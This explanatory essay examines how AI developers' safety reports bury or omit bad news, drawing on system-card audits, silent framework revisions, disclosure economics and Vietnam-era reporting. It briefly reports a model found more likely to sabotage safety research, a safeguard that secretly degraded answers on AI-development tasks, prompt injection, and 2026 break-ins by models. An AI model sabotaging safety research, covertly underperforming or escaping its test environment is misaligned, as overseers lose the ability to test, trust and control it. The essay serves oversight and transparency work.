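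Mahule's sample is the largest but the least like leading companies' system cards. The model cards came from Hugging Face, where developers of all sizes share models. The benchmark reports came from HELM, a Stanford University testing project, so they are not self-reports. The more useful finding is that safety claims had weaker support than the other claims in the sample.

Chaudhury tested whether outsiders could check the claims in developers' own disclosures using only the information released with them. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to what the developer had used. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the 21% figure represents only 13 of 61 claims. Even if the 61 were a random sample of such claims, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%.

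The remaining claims may still be true. If the company with the password-stealing agent had published only the 98.5% success rate, without describing its trials, nobody outside could have checked the figure, but it would still have been true. Companies may also have good reasons to withhold evidence. For example, publishing a detailed question about bioweapons could help someone build one. But *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) points out that limited access also makes it easier to misrepresent a system. An outside reviewer with access to the withheld material can help, as METR has done in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. STREAM also gives credit for a detail withheld as sensitive if a third party vouches for it.

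For most benchmarks in the STREAM comparison, two of the three authors scored the reporting independently and settled disagreements with the third. They also sent their judgments to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more model cards, so the companies could fix many of the gaps by copying each other. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

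No card met the other seven criteria, one of which is to include an example question. Anthropic had used a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons. Without an example from this set, readers can't tell whether a high score means the model can recall facts or plan the steps of making a weapon.

Audits like these can be too harsh if they cover only one document per model. *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of how developers of coding models disclose ethical matters, found that developers had not filled in the carbon emissions field on any of 26 model cards. The technical papers disclosed more about environmental effects, which an audit of the cards alone would have missed.

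### Worse results under a reassuring summary

A company can publish an unfavorable result and still give most readers the wrong impression through its summary. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its summary of the comparison, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, identifies several results that had got worse even though the headline was reassuring.

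The most serious finding in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 came from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute found that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behavior. Anthropic's launch announcement described the model's level of misaligned behavior as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8".

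Both statements can be true, because the announcement described an overall score. If sabotage of safety research made up 1% of that score, a sevenfold increase would raise the total by only 6%. The behavior may still be rare, since a ratio doesn't show the absolute rate. But a model that interferes with safety research could make all of its developer's other safety results less trustworthy, so it is strange to fold this finding into an overall score.

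Simula also found a decline on self-harm, but its criticism is less convincing there because Anthropic did mention "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm in the card's executive summary. The evidence on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file hijack a model, is mixed. Simula reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. Anthropic's summary described the model's vulnerability as broadly comparable to that of two predecessors and drew attention to a record low on one outside benchmark. Different tests can easily give different results, but Anthropic chose to highlight a favorable result.

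Simula also objected to a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some tasks related to developing advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic had described this safeguard in the first version of the card. On June 11 Anthropic announced a replacement that blocks such requests or passes them to an Opus model, and its apps tell the user which model answered.

Outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic did not sell access to. Simula found similar problems at OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into the training data. However, Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about the leaks.

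### Why ability scores may be more reliable

Companies seem to report scores accurately on at least one well-known public test, GPQA Diamond, which is a set of very hard science questions. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared published scores for one model from each of eight developers with its own measurements.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Standard error (points) |
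|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the eight published scores differed from Epoch's by a statistically significant amount. Six were higher, but the average excess was only 0.7 points. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Epoch's method could detect only differences of roughly 4 to 6 points or more, so it could have missed a small exaggeration. The results are good evidence against large exaggerations on GPQA, though Epoch warns that they may not carry over to other benchmarks.

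A company has little to gain from inflating a test score, because the questions have fixed answers and competitors and researchers can run them on any model on sale. They can't check a safety conclusion in the same way. To conclude that a model won't help a novice make a weapon, a developer has to judge whether exam answers translate into practical help, who might seek that help, and whether the safeguards would stop them, and it can get any of these wrong even if every score is right.

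A high score is also stronger evidence of what a model can do than a low score is of what it can't. If a model solves a hard problem without cheating, it can solve that problem, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers didn't elicit its full ability. Developers often rely on failures when they argue that a model is safe, though they mostly rely on successes to advertise it.

Independent testing is getting harder, even for ability scores. Fable 5's safeguards screened each prompt for sensitive subjects before the model could answer, and many ordinary science questions set them off. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI got 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither score measures Fable 5's own ability, because the first mixes two models and the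 second mostly reflects how often the safeguards blocked answers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to use its private questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

### Late and missing reports

Sometimes the developer has published no evidence to assess. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that this appeared to break a promise Google made to the White House in July 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google made similar commitments through the G7 later in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

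Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It first said this on April 2 and had still not published a card a week later. The Gemini report that Reed and colleagues assessed is dated June 27, about three months after the launch. OpenAI had similarly released Deep Research weeks before its system card. In both cases, the public could use the system before the developer published the full results of its safety tests.

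By 2026 Anthropic was committing to publish a system card with each major release, and the law required some of this reporting. Nearly all open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now have some kind of card too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often contained only a general warning that the model might generate harmful content, with no account of how the developer had tested it or what had gone wrong. The most popular models were no better documented than the rest.

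### Results with and without safeguards

A report can also leave out one of the two relevant kinds of test. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test a model both before and after adding safeguards. Testing beforehand estimates the harm that could follow if someone stole the model or got around its safeguards, and testing afterward checks whether the safeguards work.

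Among models from 2024 and early 2025, only OpenAI's o1 came with reasonably full results for both a version that rarely refused requests and a protected version. Anthropic gave results only for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, and Google only for protected versions of Gemini 1.5. Meta offered little more than a sentence saying it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for R1.

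Bowen and colleagues ran a small experiment to show why both tests matter. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Readers would think the two models equally risky if they saw only the first result, and if they saw only the second, they would think o1 was safe without learning how much it could reveal if its safeguards failed. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

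For the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic tested two forms of the same model. It tested Mythos 5 to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable 5 to measure what the public would get, and said it would state which one it had used each time.

### Safety frameworks that change without notice

The meaning of a company's claim that a model is below a threshold depends on the current wording of its safety framework. Companies revise these frameworks, and a reader who relies on the announcement of a new version may miss much of what changed. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions.

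Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the scope of a commitment, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of that change. If M is the number of material changes, S the number that the account does not identify at all, and P the number that it identifies only vaguely, the two rates of silent revision are:

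strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Eight of the twelve revisions came with the developer's account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were unannounced and another 134 were only partly announced. The lenient rate, which counts only unannounced changes, was therefore 30%, rising to a strict rate of 64% when partly announced changes are included. In a typical partial announcement, the developer mentioned that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive but didn't specify which ones.

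| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

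xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Developers also replaced nine files with altered text under the same web address or version label, and two of those changes were material.

Some of the unannounced changes matter a great deal for checking later claims. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as a substantial acceleration in AI research, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. It removed the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI dropped a commitment to continue enabling external research and government access, leaving only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. Its list of twelve changes omitted this.

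Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If the 173 new commitments are also counted, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. On the strict measure, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since the people who write accounts of the revisions may be keener to describe what they have added.

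The 64% shouldn't be taken as precise, because the rates depend on judgment. AI models helped with the first round of coding and did the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two of the models often disagreed with him about whether a change was fully or partly announced, though their strict rates on a test sample were only a few points lower than his. Counting changed sections of a document instead of individual commitments reduces the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The problem looks substantial on any of these measures.

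The most reliable remedy is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu checked one of Anthropic's and found that it marked all five material changes, while the written accounts published with it omitted two. Readers still have to work out which edits matter, so he proposes that developers also list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic was the only developer in the study to publish redlines, and it did so for five of its seven revisions. Its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, had no redline, and Anthropic did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes at all.

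## Why bad news is lost on its way up and out of an organization

Companies can leave out bad news without anyone meaning to hide it, as may have happened with the framework changes that Zhu traced. Economists and psychologists have studied similar patterns since the 1960s, mostly in governments, firms and laboratory experiments. Their work explains how an organization of fairly honest people can lose bad news between staff and executives, and again between executives and the public.

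### Distortion through layers of management

The economist Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), compared communication in a hierarchy to "whispering down the lane", the children's game in which a message changes as players whisper it to each other. Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* quotes his claim that error "would increase exponentially" as the chain gets longer and the message more complex. In the simplest version of this idea, each person passes the message on intact with probability q, so it survives n people with probability q^n. (Strictly speaking, the chance of an intact message falls exponentially, while the chance of an error levels off at 1.)

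Random mistakes like these would distort good and bad news equally. Downs (1964) argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that officials also slant their reports, because they care partly about their own promotion and security, which depend on their superiors. With many levels, these distortions often accumulate instead of canceling out, and the people at the top can get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Officials also interpret orders to suit themselves, so an executive who tells staff to report every problem can't be sure that the instruction will reach the bottom intact.

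Most of Downs's examples come from government, but his definition of a bureaucrat also covers employees of large companies if their own output has no market price. Safety testers at a large AI company seem to qualify, since customers pay for the model, not the test results. An executive can check an optimistic sales forecast against sales a few months later, but has no such check on an optimistic safety summary.

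Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used a similar idea to explain why firms don't grow forever. Suppose each layer of staff carries out only a fraction α of what the layer above intended. After n layers, α^n of the original intention is left. With α = 0.9 and five layers, that is 59%. Larger firms need more layers, so at some point the loss of control outweighs the gains from growth.

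These are theories, and Downs's paper in particular lists hypotheses without data. We can't use them to estimate how much distortion to expect in a given company. Managers also have a good reason to leave things out, since executives don't have time to read every tester's notes. Filtering becomes dangerous when managers drop information because it is unwelcome rather than because it is unimportant.

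### A warning that must pass through four layers

Suppose that a tester finds a serious problem and that four layers of management each pass on the warning with probability 0.8. It reaches the top with probability 0.8^4, or about 0.41. Suppose also that 20% of projects have a serious problem and that nobody ever raises a false alarm. If the chief executive hears nothing, the chance of a serious problem is:

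P(problem | silence) = (0.2 × 0.59) / (0.2 × 0.59 + 0.8) ≈ 0.13

Out of 100 such projects, 20 have a serious problem, and the executive hears about roughly 8 of those. The executive gets no warning about the other 92 projects, and about 12 of them have a serious problem. Hearing nothing should therefore lower the executive's estimate of the chance of a serious problem only from 20% to about 13%, but an executive who assumes that every problem gets reported will lower it to zero.

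No manager in this example has to behave very badly, since each passes on four out of five warnings. If each passed on 95%, almost a fifth would still not reach the top. For 95% to reach the top, each layer would have to pass on nearly 99%.

The example assumes that each layer decides independently and that a warning either arrives in full or not at all. In practice, the executive may receive a softened warning that does not make clear a decision is needed.

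### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when their careers aren't at stake. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes an experiment in which the two recruited people, supposedly to compare deodorants. During the task, each participant learned that someone named Glenn Lester should call home at once for either very good or very bad news. An actor playing Lester then came in.

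*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of 36 participants told Lester he had a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him it was good (consistent with 14 of 17 people). When it was bad, only 26% told him it was bad (consistent with 5 of 19), even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide to be plausibly due to chance. Participants in both groups said they had understood the message and felt equally responsible for delivering it, so confusion doesn't explain the gap.

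In a 1972 variation, which Head and colleagues also describe, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague had some participants meet the person the news was for and others meet a bystander. Everyone who had good news for the person concerned passed it on, but only half of those with bad news did. Of those who met the bystander, 85% said that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. If workplaces are similar, a tester might discuss an alarming result freely with colleagues but hesitate to tell the executive whose launch it would delay, so much of the company could know about a problem before the person in charge does.

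Psychologists disagree about whether people keep quiet about bad news because they dislike upsetting others or because they fear that the recipient will think badly of them. In a 1987 experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, participants who had to give someone a test score were slower to report a bad score than a good one, but only when they believed that the recipient could see them. This suggests that they were worried about how they looked. But *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, found about the same reluctance face to face, by text message and by email. Its results fit a fear of distressing the recipient better than a fear of looking bad.

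*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, finders returned good news more often than bad news in every city except Madrid, which suggests some reluctance to pass on bad news even to a recipient they would never meet. This matters for the design of reporting systems because anonymity helps people who fear blame more than people who simply hate to upset someone.

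Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, had 165 people tell a friend or a stranger how they had done on a phony test. Some questioned whether the test was valid, but only when the score was low. Testers could easily make the same mistake with an AI model. If they look for flaws in every alarming result and accept every reassuring one, the remaining errors will mostly make the model look safer than it is, even if each objection was reasonable.

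It's less clear how far these experiments apply to people whose job is to deliver bad news. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers and told them to pass budget decisions on to their subordinates. The researchers expected the students to avoid meetings and send memos when a decision was bad, but they chose to meet in person significantly more often. A clear duty to deliver bad news may therefore help. However, the students were passing news down to people with less power, and the study measured how they delivered it, not how much they left out.

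### Measures that lose their value

Test scores can mislead executives too, even though executives can read them without relying on anyone's summary. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a measure influences decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law.

Campbell cited some American police departments that were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he had probably not committed. In Texarkana, schools paid teaching contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to test questions. Campbell also cited the body counts of the Vietnam War.

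Campbell compared voting figures in Chicago with census figures. Officials took elaborate precautions against election fraud and few against a false census, but people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and power had long depended on the votes, while little had depended on the census until recently. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and the examples look chosen to fit. Still, they give some reason to be more suspicious of a safety test that can delay a release than of one that nobody acts on, even if the first has stricter procedures.

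This kind of corruption can happen without anyone reporting a false number. The Texarkana pupils did get the scores that the contractors reported. An outside evaluator discovered the problem by looking at how the contractors had produced the scores.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Executives who have the full results must still decide what to publish. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, a company can't gain by hiding anything.

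Suppose a company's test result is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and 1 the safest. The company can publish it or stay silent, but it can't lie. If readers learned nothing from silence, they would expect a silent company's result to average 0.5, so every company with a better result would publish. Readers would then realize that only companies below 0.5 were silent and lower their estimate to 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would now do better to publish, and the estimate would fall again, to 0.125. This "unraveling" continues until only a company with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers should treat silence as a zero.

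The argument assumes that publishing has no downside for the company, that readers can verify the result and agree on what it means, and that they know the company has one. Each assumption can fail for AI safety tests. For example, publication can expose trade secrets. If that downside equals 0.1 on the same scale, a company with result t gets t − 0.1 by publishing. If every company below t stays silent, readers value a silent company at t/2. These values are equal at t = 0.2, so companies with the worst 20% of results stay silent.

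Readers may also disagree about which results are good. A high hacking score may please investors but worry a regulator. A company that mainly wants to impress investors might publish a high score, or exaggerate it, so silence about hacking doesn't always mean a model is dangerous.

### When readers don't know whether a company has a result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to publish information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In his model, readers can't be sure that the manager has any information, so a company with a bad result can pass for one with no result.

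Suppose that a company has a result with probability p, and that results are again uniform from 0 to 1. The company publishes anything better than what readers assume when it is silent. Call that cutoff t. Silent companies are a mixture of two groups. A share 1 − p of all companies have no result, and their true average is 0.5. A share pt have a result below t, and their average is t/2. Readers who understand this will value a silent company at the average of the mixture, so:

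t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that the company has a result | Results it withholds | Chance that it is silent | Chance that a silent company is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Worst 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | Worst 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | Worst 9% | 10% | 90% |

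A company can keep the worst 9% of results to itself even when readers are 99% sure that it has a result. If readers are only 50% sure, a company with a result of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 can stay silent and have readers value it at 0.41. Readers also value companies that really have no result at 0.41, although their true average is 0.5.

Readers can't tell whether the human scores missing from the Gemini report were concealed. Such judgments are even harder when warnings get lost inside a company. If a warning is lost before it reaches executives, they can honestly say that they know of no problem, and readers can't distinguish their ignorance from concealment.

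In Dye's model, readers can put pressure on a company if they know a result exists, even if they can't see it. If a company announced each safety test before running it, readers would know there was a result (p would be 1 for that test), and the unraveling argument would apply again if its other assumptions hold. Anthropic's promise to disclose that each redaction exists works similarly.

A rule that requires companies to publish every result but doesn't require them to test could discourage testing. In Dye's model, a company that can hide bad results is never worse off for testing. If it must publish everything, readers will know that a silent company hasn't tested and will value it at 0.5. Testing also gives 0.5 on average, but the figure could be much lower, so a cautious company might choose not to test.

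### Do readers treat silence with enough suspicion?

All these calculations assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which one player could disclose private information to another. The informed players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence.

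The informed players also predicted the others' responses accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to these predictions. So people seem to withhold more when they expect readers to be naive, rather than benefiting from that naivety by accident.

In Dye's model, if naive readers assume that a silent company is average, it will hide every result below 0.5. When 90% of companies have a result, they withhold the worst half, compared with the worst 24% if readers aren't naive. The true average among silent companies is then about 0.3, while readers still believe it is 0.5.

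The players in the experiment had no expertise to draw on and little at stake, so a regulator or a specialist journalist might do better. But readers of safety reports seldom get the repeated feedback that would teach them to be suspicious. They may not learn what a company left out for years, or at all.

### Ways to get bad news through

Organizations can give bad news more than one route. Downs argued that leaders need duplicate channels and ways around middle management, even though these look inefficient, to check how much the official channel distorts information. In the example with four layers, suppose the tester can also report to a safety officer who passes on 80% of warnings directly to the chief executive. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one warning arrives rises from 41% to 88%. If no warning arrived by either route, the estimated chance of a serious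 problem would fall from 20% to about 3%.

But the routes may not be independent. If both start with the same tester, who keeps quiet 20% of the time, the chance that bad news gets through can't exceed 80%, however many channels are added above the tester. A second channel can also fail if its staff report to the executive whose project is in trouble. Independent channels have drawbacks too. Downs warned that trying to control one complex organization tends to create another, and that leaders fear thorough investigations by outsiders because they know how much irrational behavior these could uncover.

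Superiors can also discount what they hear. The executive who puts the chance of a problem at 13% after hearing nothing is doing this correctly, but still won't know which projects have the problems. Discounting also requires a decent estimate of how many warnings get lost on the way up, which an executive could get by sending some harmless test warnings from the bottom and counting how many arrive. Applying the same discount to everyone is unfair to candid employees, because the executive will mark down their reports as if they had exaggerated, and they may start exaggerating to compensate.

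Reports may need less discounting when employees trust their supervisors. The Decision Lab describes a 1986 study by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani, who surveyed over 300 employees of a public utility. Employees who trusted their supervisors and found them supportive reported distorting information less, while those whose roles were unclear reported distorting it more. Because the employees were describing their own behavior, the correlation with trust could partly arise because people who dislike their boss are more willing to admit to distortion.

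A confidential reporting system lets people bypass their superiors. The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 hit the mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots had reason to be wary of confessing mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, began collecting the reports instead.

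Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report a mistake or hazard to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the report. A pilot who files within 10 days of an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or license suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This immunity is hard to abuse because it doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and it isn't available to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

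People have filed well over a million reports, which is strong evidence that they will describe their own mistakes if they believe the protection is real. The number of crashes the system has prevented is much harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The reports also can't show how common a mistake is, because pilots who think the FAA noticed their error have a stronger reason to file than those who think nobody saw it.

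At an AI company, a similar system would be most useful for mistakes such as wrongly telling a model that it has no internet access, as testers did before some of the 2026 break-ins. The person responsible may be the first to notice the mistake and has an obvious reason to keep quiet. The system would be less useful to a tester whose finding is unwelcome because it could delay a launch. That tester hasn't broken any rule, and a regulator's promise not to impose a fine wouldn't help if the tester risks losing a promotion or a job.

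## Military reports that misrepresented real conditions

NASA can collect honest reports from pilots partly because it has no power over their licenses, whereas military officers usually report to the people who decide their promotions. In Vietnam, in the US Army at home and in Afghanistan, officers reported figures that made conditions look better than they were. Later testimony, surveys and audits revealed much of what those officers knew at the time.

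### Body counts in Vietnam

American leaders wanted encouraging numbers from Vietnam years before they sent combat units there. In May 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a reporter that every quantitative measure showed the United States winning, according to Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history by a former CIA officer. The following February, intelligence analysts drafted a gloomy estimate that listed poor morale, weak leadership and Communist infiltration of the South Vietnamese army. The CIA's director, John McCone, sent it back and told them to seek the views of senior policymakers. The final version, in April 1963, described the situation as improving, but by November it had clearly got worse.

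When American troops fought in Vietnam, there was no front line whose movement could show which side was winning. General William Westmoreland, who commanded them from 1964 to 1968, aimed to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. Headquarters therefore asked units how many they had killed, and superiors judged commanders partly by the numbers they reported.

Douglas Kinnard, a brigadier general who became a professor after retiring, later sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, according to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. About 116 of them (67%) replied, according to a publisher's description on World of Books. Nearly two-thirds of those who replied said the body count was "often inflated", according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*. One wrote that many commanders had sent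 false reports to avoid losing their commands.

According to an obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), Kinnard later gave the figure as 61% and the wording as "grossly exaggerated". "Often inflated" is a weaker claim, because it could describe counts that were only slightly too high. If 61% of the 116 generals who replied called the counts inflated, that is about 71 people, so at least 41% of all 173 generals surveyed held that view, whatever the others thought. But the survey measured opinions, so it can't show how many of the reported dead were real.

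Another general shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies. Some commanders ignored the count. General Frederick Weyand told an interviewer that he didn't know his division's body count and didn't much care, according to HistoryNet.

An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine about military strategy, defends collecting body counts because much of the war was against large, well-equipped units, so enemy losses mattered. It argues that the bigger American mistake was to underestimate how many casualties the enemy would accept and how far it could limit them by choosing when to fight. If that is right, an accurate body count would still have misled Westmoreland about how close he was to winning.

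Other figures were wrong for more innocent reasons. Late in 1967, headquarters discovered that it had been seriously undercounting South Vietnamese combat deaths since at least the start of 1966. *The War in Numbers* explains that the South Vietnamese reports left out men who died of their wounds after reaching medical care. This made any comparison of enemy and allied deaths look more favorable to the allies than it should have.

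### How many enemies were left

To judge whether attrition was working, Westmoreland's headquarters, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), also had to estimate how many enemy fighters remained. In mid-1967 it predicted that the enemy would soon reach the "crossover point", where losses exceed replacements. A sudden rise in the estimated number of fighters would have made that prediction hard to defend.

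MACV, the US military command in Vietnam, had fairly reliable figures for the enemy's regular units, but its count of guerrillas and militia was old and poorly researched. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, found a captured document that put these irregular forces at 50,000 in one province, Binh Dinh, where the official count was 4,500. After studying many more reports, he concluded that the enemy had about 600,000 people in South Vietnam. Others at the CIA thought this was too high but agreed MACV's total was much too low.

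| Date | Source of the estimate | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | National Intelligence Estimate | 285,000 to 305,000 |
| December 1966 | Adams | 600,000 |
| May 1967 | MACV | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA, answering the State Department | About 500,000, perhaps more |
| August 1967 | MACV, with two militias at their new, higher figures | 420,000 to 431,000 |
| September 1967 | Agreement between MACV and the CIA | 249,000, with no figure for militia |
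| November 1967 | Special National Intelligence Estimate | 208,000 at most |

The two militias in the August figure were the self-defense forces, part-time fighters in Communist-held villages, and the secret self-defense forces, their counterparts in areas under government control. Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, gave the higher total in a cable on August 20 and recommended leaving both militias out. MACV had been giving reporters a total of about 299,000. Abrams wrote that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that the press would draw a gloomy and mistaken conclusion from the increase. The cable is unusually good evidence of motive because Abrams gave this reason himself while arguing for the exclusion.

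Adams said that General Phillip Davidson, who had taken over intelligence at MACV that year, had started the push to drop the militias. He made this claim in an interview (LBJ Presidential Library, *Oral History Transcript*, 1984) when he was about to go to trial over the same accusations, so he had an interest in the answer.

In September the CIA sent its chief adviser on Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon to settle on a number. He cabled that MACV was stonewalling, apparently on orders to stay below 300,000. According to Carver's deputy, George Allen, a senior official, Robert Komer, told Carver that the true figure was "beside the point" because a higher one would leak and cause a public disaster. After three days of argument, Carver accepted 249,000. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, had told him to reach an agreement, but witnesses disagree about whether Helms also ordered him to give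 in. Helms said in 1992 that it hadn't mattered which figures they agreed on.

The formal estimate in November was lower still. A reader who compared it with the one from July 1966 would have thought that the enemy had lost nearly 100,000 people. The low numbers were in the conclusions at the front, but the explanation that the categories had changed and that the enemy's whole organization was considerably larger came deep inside the document. MACV told the press that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000.

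That September the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, asked the CIA for a list of only positive developments. Helms sent one with a note saying that it wasn't a true picture of the war. Allen says that Rostow removed the note before giving the list to President Johnson.

### Were the militias a different kind of force?

MACV had a reasonable case for counting the militias separately. A part-time village fighter was not equivalent to a trained soldier, and MACV had little solid information about the militias' numbers. A CIA memorandum accepted MACV's categories as a sensible definition of the combat threat. The CIA wanted to count militias and political organizers as well because it was trying to describe the whole insurgency. R. Jack Smith, who ran the CIA's analysis at the time, later called the evidence for the higher figure "spongy".

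The Communists' nationwide Tet Offensive, which began on January 30, 1968, gave this defense some support. War on the Rocks' *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong* cites the scholar James Wirtz, who pointed out that the attacking Viet Cong forces seemed too small to fit the CIA's estimates. Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the offensive showed that the figures agreed in Saigon had been about right. Neither argument is conclusive, because the Communists may not have committed all their forces at once.

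A fair change of definition requires recalculating the old figures on the new basis. Otherwise, dropping a category of people from the enemy count looks the same as defeating them. The CIA's Saigon office noticed a related problem in comparisons of the two sides. Part-time helpers did many jobs for the Viet Cong that uniformed full-time troops did for the allies, so excluding the helpers from the count made the enemy look weaker than it was.

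Some of the officers who defended MACV's number did not believe it. Ford reports that Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the count, told Allen in July 1967 that he personally agreed with an estimate of 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the lower figure in Saigon, told Allen years later that "of course" he had not believed it. These accounts may be partial, since Ford wrote his history for the CIA and Allen had sided with Adams. However, Hawkins and General Joseph McChristian, Davidson's predecessor, gave similar accounts when they testified in February 1985 in Westmoreland's lawsuit against CBS. Westmoreland had sued in 1982 over a program that accused him of manipulating the estimate, and he dropped the case shortly after the two officers testified.

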